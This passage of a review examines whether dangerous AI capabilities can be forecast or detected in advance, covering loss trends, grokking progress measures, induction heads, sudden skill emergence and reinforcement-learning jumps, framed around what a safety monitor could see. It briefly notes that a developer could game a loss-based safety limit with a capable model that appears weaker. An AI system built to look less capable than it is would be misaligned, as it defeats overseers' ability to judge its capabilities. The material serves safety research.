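Even if the forecast is wrong, the experiment still shows a monitor something useful about the present model. If a few hundred examples are enough to teach a checkpoint a dangerous skill, anyone who steals the weights could teach it that skill too. But the experiment requires a training set of dangerous examples, which is itself a hazard.

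### How often the trends hold

These are favourable cases, in which researchers chose a few tasks and designed a method for them. To see how often ordinary tasks follow a simple trend, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

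Lourie and colleagues counted 39% of tasks as predictable, but that doesn't necessarily mean forecasts fail 61% of the time. They counted a task only if a straight line fitted its results after a simple transformation, so a task with a smooth S-shaped curve could be left out. Some tasks may also have looked trendless because none of the models were good enough. On the other hand, fitting a curve to existing results is easier than forecasting new ones. The 39% describes one collection of well-known tests, and nobody knows the figure for dangerous skills.

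Lourie and colleagues' other findings are harder to dismiss. Developers measure loss on a validation set, which is text kept out of training, and the choice of text can reverse a conclusion. On a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text looked better when the validation set was ordinary web pages, but models trained on another looked better when it was computer code. They also compared two studies that had trained models on the same text and shared ten tasks. Three of the tasks showed different trends in the two studies. For one of the three, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend disappeared in one study only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

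Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that a forecast for multiple-choice tests also has to account for the wrong options. Others have looked for easier tasks that can serve as early indicators. According to Berti and colleagues, one such attempt, by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, found that emergent abilities were harder to predict than other abilities but not entirely unpredictable.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a more recent review of the evidence, suggests why the record is so uneven. It cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss corresponds to capability across models that differ in size, design and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), as long as the training data is the same. If the data differs, models with the same loss may have different skills.

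Unfortunately, developers change the data all the time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public training text and each year's public methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data let them reach the same performance with 12 times less compute, and better methods with 3.7 times less. Their experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs, so the ratio may differ at large scale. But if it is similar, forecasts across model generations depend on holding data fixed, even though data has improved more than methods.

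### When a smooth curve changes slope

The loss is the more reliable half of the method, but it can also surprise people. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

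At either rate, the loss changes only slightly from month to month, but the faster rate leaves much less time to respond. In the earlier example, a fall in loss from 2.05 to 2.00 raised the score from 8% to 50%. That fall would take more than two years at the old rate and less than four months at the new one. A developer who knew exactly how loss relates to the dangerous skill could still prepare far too slowly.

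The reason the slope changed is unclear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up within a few months by applying the research and unused computing power it had accumulated. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the company admits its sample of code is small.

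The graph also plots loss against dates, while scaling laws relate loss to compute, data and model size. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help settle the matter. If gw is right, the relationship between compute and loss may not have changed, and people inside OpenAI who knew its training plans could have predicted the acceleration, while outsiders who extended the line from 2022 to 2025 could not have.

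### The same loss can mean different skills

Capability scores haven't followed the loss closely. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but isn't affected by later training.

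In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI looked for changes of slope in capability scores. Progress sped up on three of the four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The fourth measure followed a single straight line. It is based on a test that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on that kind of task.

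Capabilities have sped up while loss was nearly flat, but in 2026 the reverse happened. OpenAI's loss improved faster than its trend, while two broad capability indices stayed on theirs. To explain this gap, METR researchers have suggested, as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Because mismatches have occurred in both directions, predicting capabilities from loss has a poor record.

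In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how fast the relationship between pretraining loss and capability drifts in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose about half as fast as scores for the best open models, with a range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. The drift may not be the same in the leading companies' private models, but a monitor who fitted a loss-to-score curve a year ago should expect its predictions to be too low for today's models.

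How well loss predicts capability matters because Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a safety limit. They would agree not to go below a certain value, judged alongside other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers can measure loss easily, without deciding in advance which skills are dangerous. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea as one part of a larger scheme, but warn that developers could game it. For example, they note that someone could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it is.

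Pachocki acknowledges that loss is detached from tests people can act on. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics from a model with a loss of about 0.76 and expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A monitor could use the 0.68 to 0.70 range to decide when to run more tests, but would have to choose those tests without knowing which skills to look for.

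## What happens inside a network before it suddenly generalises?

A network's weights may show that a skill is coming even when its loss and test scores don't. The best-studied example is grokking, or delayed generalisation. Researchers have worked out in detail what happens during the delay because the networks are tiny and their tasks are simple.

### How Power and colleagues found the delay

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables like multiplication tables. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The researchers trained the network on half of the entries and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from how the symbols combined.

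The network answered nearly all its training examples correctly within 1,000 training steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half of the table until about step 100,000, and its accuracy there became nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000. Its loss on these unseen entries rose for most of the wait. An engineer following normal practice would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples, and would have stopped the run.

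On these figures, the improvement could have taken up to nine-tenths of the run. It looks sudden on a graph whose horizontal axis goes up in powers of ten, but it may not meet a strict definition of abrupt emergence.

The length of the delay depends on how much data the network is trained on. For a table of ways to shuffle five objects, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50% when the training set was around 25–30% of the table. At that rate, cutting the training set from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long. With much more data, the delay mostly disappears. But the network failed completely on a few tables. On one, it did not generalise within the allotted steps even with 95% of the entries. A monitor who saw perfect training scores and chance-level test scores couldn't tell whether a run was about to generalise or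 never would.

### How the trained network adds

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what happens during the wait by analysing a network that had learned to add modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which in this experiment was also one training step. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping to reduce the loss. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

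The network adds a and b by rotation, much like turning the hand of a 113-hour clock by a hours, then by b more, and reading off where it stops. It computes these rotations using sine and cosine waves.

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle, recorded as cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how far round the circle each number moves the hand.
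2. It combines the two rotations with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

One circle isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, for example, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

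Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five waves raised the loss significantly, but deleting everything except the five waves lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly hurting performance.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues knew which waves the finished network used, so they could look for the same waves in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the visible score is still flat.

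Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key waves (and a constant) remain in its output. If it is low, the adding circuit works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key waves. If it is low, the network can get those examples right without the circuit, by memorising them.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
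|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the rotation method. The rise in excluded loss shows this, since it means that removing the key waves hurt the network's performance more and more. The sudden improvement on the test came only in the last phase, when weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers.

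About 8,000 epochs passed between the start of circuit formation and the drop in test loss. That is a fifth of the run, equivalent to 20 days of a 100-day run, and would be a generous lead time for a monitor who knew what to measure. The order of events is also worrying for anyone who relies on ordinary tests, because the network contained most of a working method while its test score showed no sign of it. Restricted loss works rather like elicitation, in that it reveals an ability that the rest of the network masks.

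### Hidden progress with nothing to memorise

In this example, memorised answers concealed the circuit, but progress can also be invisible when a network has no chance to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a puzzle called sparse parity. The main experiments used fresh examples at every step, so the networks could not memorise the answers. In one version of the puzzle, the network receives 50 random bits and has to say whether the number of ones among three of them is odd or even, without being told which three. There are 19,600 possible trios, and finding two of the right bits is no help, because the third still flips the answer half the time.

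With almost every network design, the error rate stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. The network does not seem to have been searching at random until it got lucky. A random search would have succeeded very early in some runs, but Barak and colleagues saw no such success in a million runs. The time a network needed also depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw.

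What actually happens is that training strengthens the weights on the three relevant bits slightly more than the others, and the difference builds up. Barak and colleagues analysed this process mathematically in a simplified network. Each of the three important weights grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three start at 1, they share a value w that follows

dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t)

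where t is training time in suitable units. Each doubling of w takes half as long as the one before. The other weights stay where they are, and for most of the run their combined effect drowns out the three that matter. Barak and colleagues proved that, with enough input bits, such a network spends nearly all its training time with an error rate of at least 49%.

In this simplified case, a monitor could forecast the jump exactly from two early readings, because 1/w falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the moment of success. Taking those readings seems to require knowing which weights matter, which is the answer to the puzzle. Barak and colleagues avoided this problem in ordinary networks by recording the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure grew during the plateau and behaved differently when they trained a network on pure noise.

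The comparison with noise is valuable because it tests for false alarms, which most work on progress measures doesn't do. However, the researchers knew to look at weight changes because they had worked out the mathematics of this particular puzzle. A language model learns many things at once, so the largest change in its weights wouldn't show which skill was about to emerge.

### Why the general solution wins

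Neither study fully explains why a network that already gets every training example right should go on to replace its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe a competition between two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. Training with weight decay minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

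where α sets the strength of the decay. After the network has every training example right, it can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, but that takes larger weights, which the second term penalises. The circuit that produces the same confidence from smaller weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one, therefore gradually takes over. Grokking happens if the efficient circuit is the one that generalises and the network learns it more slowly. In a simple simulation, test loss never fell when the researchers made the generalising circuit less efficient, and the delay disappeared when both circuits learned at the same speed.

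The amount of data matters because a memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a general rule covers new examples without storing anything more. So there should be a critical dataset size above which the general rule becomes more efficient than memorising. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this idea and tested them, mainly on addition modulo 113.

First, they trained networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that had learned the general rule did not. The next two predictions were about what they call ungrokking. They took a network with perfect test accuracy and continued training it on a small subset of the same data. Test accuracy fell almost to zero if the subset was below a critical size, and changing the strength of the weight decay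 did not change that threshold.

The fourth prediction was that evenly matched circuits might leave a network stuck partway to generalising, though the theory didn't require this. In 200 runs near the critical size, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, and one settled at 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. A monitor who sees a dangerous skill level off at 50% therefore can't assume that it has stopped improving.

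The theory correctly predicted two behaviours that the researchers believed nobody had reported, which is much stronger support than explaining known curves. But it depends on weight decay, and Power and colleagues' most famous run used none. Varma and colleagues suspect that training also favours efficient circuits in some other, weaker way, and they acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. Weight size clearly matters somehow, since Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, used an approach based on it to produce or remove grokking.

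The theory also explains the sharp jump by assuming that there are no intermediate circuits between the memorising and generalising ones. Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to contain many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. If so, skills in large models may often improve in smaller stages than grokking would suggest.

### Why these measures don't give advance warning

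Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted and excluded loss at epoch 1,400 only because they had already identified the five key waves in the finished network, at epoch 40,000. Another seed can lead to a different set, so even fully understanding one run doesn't show which waves to look for in the next. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work, that the measures apply to small networks on one task, and that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

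They also tracked two quantities that don't require a list of key waves. The first, how concentrated the network's weights were on a few waves, rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already falling. The second, the sum of squared weights, fell smoothly beforehand, but it isn't a dependable sign either. A 2023 experiment by Kumar and colleagues produced grokking on modular addition without weight decay, and the weights grew as the network generalised.

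The meaning of "progress measure" has also weakened. Barak and colleagues introduced the term for a quantity that predicts how long a network will take to succeed. Nanda and colleagues wanted a quantity that changes smoothly before the jump and has a causal link to it. *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as a quantity that shows whether the phenomenon is occurring. A monitor needs the first kind, but a measure can meet the last definition without giving any advance warning.

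Gu and colleagues also criticise the theory behind these measures, arguing that researchers had shown what networks look like after weight decay takes effect without proving that those features make a network generalise. In their analysis of modular arithmetic, weight decay spaces the network's internal representations of the numbers evenly, and the successful measures detect this spacing indirectly. But even spacing isn't sufficient for grokking, because the training examples also have to be close enough to the unseen ones in the table of all possible pairs for the network to imitate them.

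They tested this by choosing which parts of the table to leave out of training. When they trained a network on a random 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, test accuracy eventually reached 100%. When they left out a large square block, test accuracy peaked at 57%. When they left out a wide strip, it stayed below 8% and the network never grokked. If their theory is right, a monitor who tracked only the even spacing could raise a false alarm in a run like the one with the missing strip.

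Gu and colleagues' criticism of earlier measures is persuasive, but it also applies to their own replacement, the average distance between the representations of neighbouring numbers. This distance is far easier to calculate than restricted loss, and it follows test loss closely for four different prime numbers. It therefore describes grokking well but is a poor warning, since a monitor who can measure test loss already has the same information. Calculating it also requires knowing which numbers are neighbours. When Gu and colleagues added more layers to the network, the distance kept falling while test accuracy swung sharply up and down.

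### Measures that need only labelled examples

The most serious attempt to avoid relying on task-specific knowledge is *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026), which divides a network into two parts. The encoder, which is every layer except the last, turns an input into a list of numbers called a representation. The readout, which is the last layer, turns the representation into an answer. The paper's measures require examples with known answers, but not knowledge of the rule that connects inputs to answers.

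The main measure is the critical dimension. The researchers group the representations by correct answer, forming one cloud of points per answer. They then project the clouds at random into fewer and fewer dimensions and check whether a flat boundary can still separate them. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds can be separated at least half the time. A low value means the encoder has sorted the inputs well enough for almost any simple readout to use them.

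Chou and colleagues measured the critical dimension in two kinds of network on three tasks: modular addition, combining shuffles of five objects, and sparse parity. It fell gradually during training. Between 20% and 80% of the fall measured on training examples came before grokking began, as did between 5% and 50% of the fall measured on test examples. Meanwhile, the readout adapted mainly to the training examples. They conclude that the encoder improves slowly throughout training, while the readout fits the training data too early and has to catch up later.

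This removes part of the limit, because nobody has to reverse-engineer the finished network and the same measure works on three quite different tasks. A monitor could calculate it at each checkpoint for any skill with a labelled test and a fixed set of answers. It wouldn't cover a skill nobody had thought to test, and it is unclear how to apply it to open-ended work such as planning a cyberattack.

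The evidence that this fall gives a warning is much weaker. The percentages are shares of the total fall, which nobody knows until training ends. If only 5% of the fall comes before the jump, a monitor would see a slight decline and have no reason to act on it. For two of their three tasks, Chou and colleagues also define the start of grokking as the point where test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum. That is a reasonable way to divide up a completed run, but a monitor can't use it during training.

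The comparison runs weren't a proper test for false alarms either, because their settings were chosen to remove the grokking pattern. Monitoring requires a test of how the measure behaves when a network memorises its examples and never generalises. Two of the three runs training a transformer on sparse parity showed no clear grokking and may have come close to this case by accident, but two runs are too few to estimate how often the critical dimension falls without generalisation following.

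The measure can also miss a jump. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images of handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights and training on only 1,000 images. Chou and colleagues re-examined the case and called it spurious, because the encoder got worse during the wait and the network's final accuracy was only about 80%, compared with nearly 98% for a standard method. They may be right that this isn't real grokking, but the test score still rose after a long delay. The critical dimension had been going up, so a monitor waiting for it to fall would have received no warning.

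Another of their tools, a simple new readout trained on the frozen encoder, did better in that case. During the wait, its training and test accuracy were much closer together than those of the network's own readout. Unlike the critical dimension, this method directly tests whether the current checkpoint has an ability that its outputs don't show, so it may be more useful to a monitor than a curve whose endpoint is unknown.

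All of these experiments used networks far smaller than commercial ones, and many of the networks were trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. Language model pretraining differs in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has shown that the numerical results on grokking carry over. The lead time of a fifth of a run in Nanda and colleagues' experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how much warning a developer of a large model would get.

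## Do language models learn skills suddenly during training?

Most grokking experiments repeat the same training examples many times, but sudden gains also occur without this repetition. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that went through their data only once and did badly on both training and test examples until they abruptly mastered the task. The networks had gradually built up useful internal features beforehand. Researchers have also found sudden gains in real language models, though mainly in small models and for elementary skills.

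### The induction-head transition

A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. For each token, an attention head gives every earlier token a weight and passes forward information from the tokens with the highest weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a passage and "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that this takes two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" has a record of "Mrs". The second, the induction head, finds the token whose record matches the current token and makes that token more likely to come next. This mechanism works for any pair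 of tokens, even a random pair that never appeared in training.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how well each model used context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. The later token is easier to predict for a model that can use the preceding text. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training token, and stayed there afterward. A difference of 0.4 means the right token's probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

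Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump, the only place where the loss began to fall faster rather than more slowly. Such a bump is unusual because the loss averages over many kinds of text. Olsson and colleagues would expect learning arithmetic, for example, to barely show on the curve. The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

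The evidence that induction heads caused the improvement is strong for small models. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, so one-layer models can't form one, and they didn't go through the transition. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could use a token together with the one before it, one-layer models did go through the transition, and deeper models went through it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models also took away much of their ability to use context. For the largest models, the researchers had only 15 checkpoints and removed no heads, so some other change, such as the model learning to combine its layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

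*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar jump in a small transformer that had to label an item by finding its match in the prompt. At first the network only guessed between the two labels in the prompt. Then its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as the induction circuit formed.

The transition took up about 1–2% of training for the large models of 2022. A transition of the same length, 2.5 billion tokens, would take up 0.025% of a run on 10 trillion tokens, or 36 minutes if the run lasted 100 days.

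### The same skill at different times

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, asked whether a skill arrives at the same point in training each time a developer repeats a run with a different seed. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They studied five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each. Each run had 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

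Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. The four tasks were to finish copying a string, complete a word that had already appeared in the prompt, continue a numbered list, and choose the correct one of two names in a sentence. Baherwani and colleagues counted a skill as learned if the model's top prediction was correct at the last checkpoint. They defined the point of emergence as the earliest step at which the top prediction was correct, and estimated it as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

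To find when a model learned a skill, the researchers tested the middle one of 154 checkpoints, discarded the half of the run that couldn't contain the change, and repeated the process on the remaining half. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The search works only if a model keeps a skill after learning it, and they checked that the models did.

All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the string, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but models of the same size learned at very different times. A monitor therefore can't reliably predict when a skill will appear in one run from when it appeared in another, even if the runs differ only in their random seed.

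The probability of the correct token stayed very low until the skill emerged, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Because probability is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. The checkpoints were 0.7% of the run apart, or about 17 hours in a 100-day run, and the change itself may have been much faster.

Testing one prompt at a time makes learning look more sudden than an ordinary benchmark would. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts, the same model learned to answer them at different training steps. A score averaged over hundreds of benchmark questions would blend these jumps into a more gradual rise. This may partly explain why Du and colleagues, who tested much larger models on whole exams, saw scores climb gradually once they were above chance.

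### What changes at the jump

To find out what the models had learned, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had a skill with the checkpoint just before it.

1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention pattern.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replaced one head's pattern with the later version, and measured how much the right token's probability rose. They repeated this for every head.
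3. They took the 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced all of their patterns together.

Replacing several heads recovered most of the skill in a checkpoint that didn't yet have it. Replacing fewer recovered less, so the skill depended on several heads together. In the copying task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model should copy. In the task with two names, one head had switched most of its weight from "John", the wrong answer, to "Mary".

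The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed to use the information, and mainly lacked the ability to find it in the prompt. A monitor could not have detected this precursor of the skill in the same way, because the replacement patterns come from the later checkpoint. The experiment is also somewhat biased toward the explanation, because the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt used to test them. However, different copying prompts did rely on some of the same heads. The overlap averaged 23% in the 410-million-weight models, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads.

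Experiments on artificial data suggest why attention patterns might form abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell depends on just three neighbouring cells in the row above. The loss fell smoothly when rows were short, but as rows got longer, it stayed flat for longer before dropping. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps, even though the rule was the same. Nudging the model's attention towards the relevant cells almost eliminated the delay, so the main difficulty was learning which cells to attend to.

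If this also applies to more advanced skills, the ones that depend on a few details in a long document may be especially likely to appear suddenly. Finding a security flaw in a large program could be one such skill. Baherwani and colleagues didn't test anything that complicated, and they say it is an open question whether their results extend to harder skills or to models with more than a billion weights.

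### Runs that never learn the skill

Zhao and colleagues found that some finished models had a skill while others of the same size lacked it. Random variation in when models learn the skill could explain this. Suppose a model is equally likely to learn it at any time between steps 50,000 and 200,000, and training stops at step 143,000. About 62% of runs would end with the skill. If a larger model learns it between steps 20,000 and 120,000, all of its runs would end with it.

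This can't be the whole explanation, because some runs settle on a different solution. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, small language models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler one based on word order, while the test used sentences for which the rules give different answers. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. The three-layer models clustered around 70%, so in this case the larger models' scores varied more. A monitor therefore shouldn't assume that a model which lacks a skill will learn it later.

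In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with exam questions, the training loss didn't show which models had succeeded. The models' losses on ordinary training text formed one smooth cluster, even though their losses on the questions split into two. In the addition experiments, successful models first appeared at a size well below the one at which most runs succeeded, so a developer who trains a single small model and sees it fail hasn't shown that models of that size can't learn the skill.

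### How jumps add up to a smooth curve

If models learn skills suddenly, one might expect the loss to fall in steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain why it might not. They propose that a model learns many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that it either has each one or doesn't. It learns the most frequently useful skills first. If k is a skill's place in this order, the share of tokens that require it is

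p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss on the tokens that require it from b to a. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of about

L = a + (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

This is a smooth power law like those researchers observe. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 for the Pythia models. The table uses that value and assumes that each skill lowers the loss from 5 to 1 on the tokens that require it.

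| Skill | Share of tokens that require it | Fall in average loss when the model learns it |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.9% | 0.32 |
| 10th | 0.65% | 0.026 |
| 100th | 0.054% | 0.0022 |
| 1,000th | 0.0045% | 0.00018 |

The model learns all four skills equally suddenly, but only the first few would be visible in the average loss. The 1,000th skill matters for only about one token in 22,000. A dangerous skill that is rare in the training text could therefore appear suddenly without visibly changing the loss.

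Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 500 versions of the sparse parity puzzle, some much more common in the training data than others. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped. Because the drops came at different times, the overall loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, at least in data designed to suit it.

Ordinary text fits the theory less well. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at just one size, but on most tokens it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on more than one skill. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any gradual curve could be the sum of many small jumps. They acknowledge that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and that a smooth process might be a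 simpler explanation. They also had only one run at each size, so some of the single drops may have been noise.

Baherwani and colleagues have since tested one of these skills more directly. Continuing a numbered list was among the four tasks they studied, and models learned it abruptly within individual runs.

The theory also suggests a way to forecast when skills will appear. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, a skill that is useful half as often takes twice as long to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this assumption, since a model based on it usually underestimates how fast the loss falls over training steps. Developers would also have to estimate how often a skill such as planning a cyberattack is useful in their training text.

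### Breakthroughs hidden in the average loss

All of these tests require researchers to choose a skill first. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to find sudden changes without doing so. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss in two ways. It follows each example separately, and it divides each change in the weights into movements along different directions. For an example x and a direction b, the contribution to the change in loss is roughly

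(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

plus a correction for curvature. The method then groups the examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a model with 9 million weights that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When the researchers grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, no group was more than about 51% carries. With POLCA, one group was 97% carries, so the method had picked out a recognisable part of arithmetic that the ordinary curves did not reveal. In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

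They also report that about 36% of the POLCA groups had a hidden breakthrough, meaning one that began after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. This is weaker evidence of sudden learning than it seems, because they locate a breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. A sharp change along one direction can also coincide with slower changes along others, so the model's performance on those examples may improve gradually.

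The method might reveal a skill that nobody monitoring the model had thought to test. But it identifies groups of examples, and somebody still has to work out what the examples in each group have in common. It also needs very frequent checkpoints, which Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge may be too expensive for large models. In their addition experiment, they took measurements every 20 steps, 50 times as often as Pythia's developers saved checkpoints for most of training.

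### Jumps during reinforcement learning

All-or-nothing scoring affects only the test results in pretraining, but it can make the learning itself sudden in reinforcement learning, where the score is the reward.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion weights to write programs for a puzzle game in a programming language they had invented. Before training, the model couldn't solve these problems even in 128 attempts each. When they rewarded only complete solutions, it learned nothing because it never produced one. They then started with about 100 training steps that gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and afterwards went back to rewarding only complete solutions. Fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct for roughly 450 steps, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

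In a second experiment, the same model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls. Its success rate stayed near zero until about step 200 of 300, then jumped to around 70%. Afterwards it also solved 60–70% of some problems that combined features it had only practised separately, up from almost none. A sudden gain on rewarded tasks can therefore extend to related skills. On a harder set of puzzles, however, the model's partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and it never produced a complete solution.

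Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer an explanation for when learning is sudden. They analysed a simplified transformer that earns a reward only if it completes every step of a task. The strength of the learning signal is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

where L is the number of steps and Δ is roughly the probability of getting each one right.

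| Probability of getting each step right | Signal from 5-step tasks | Signal from 15-step tasks | Signal from 45-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | practically 0 |
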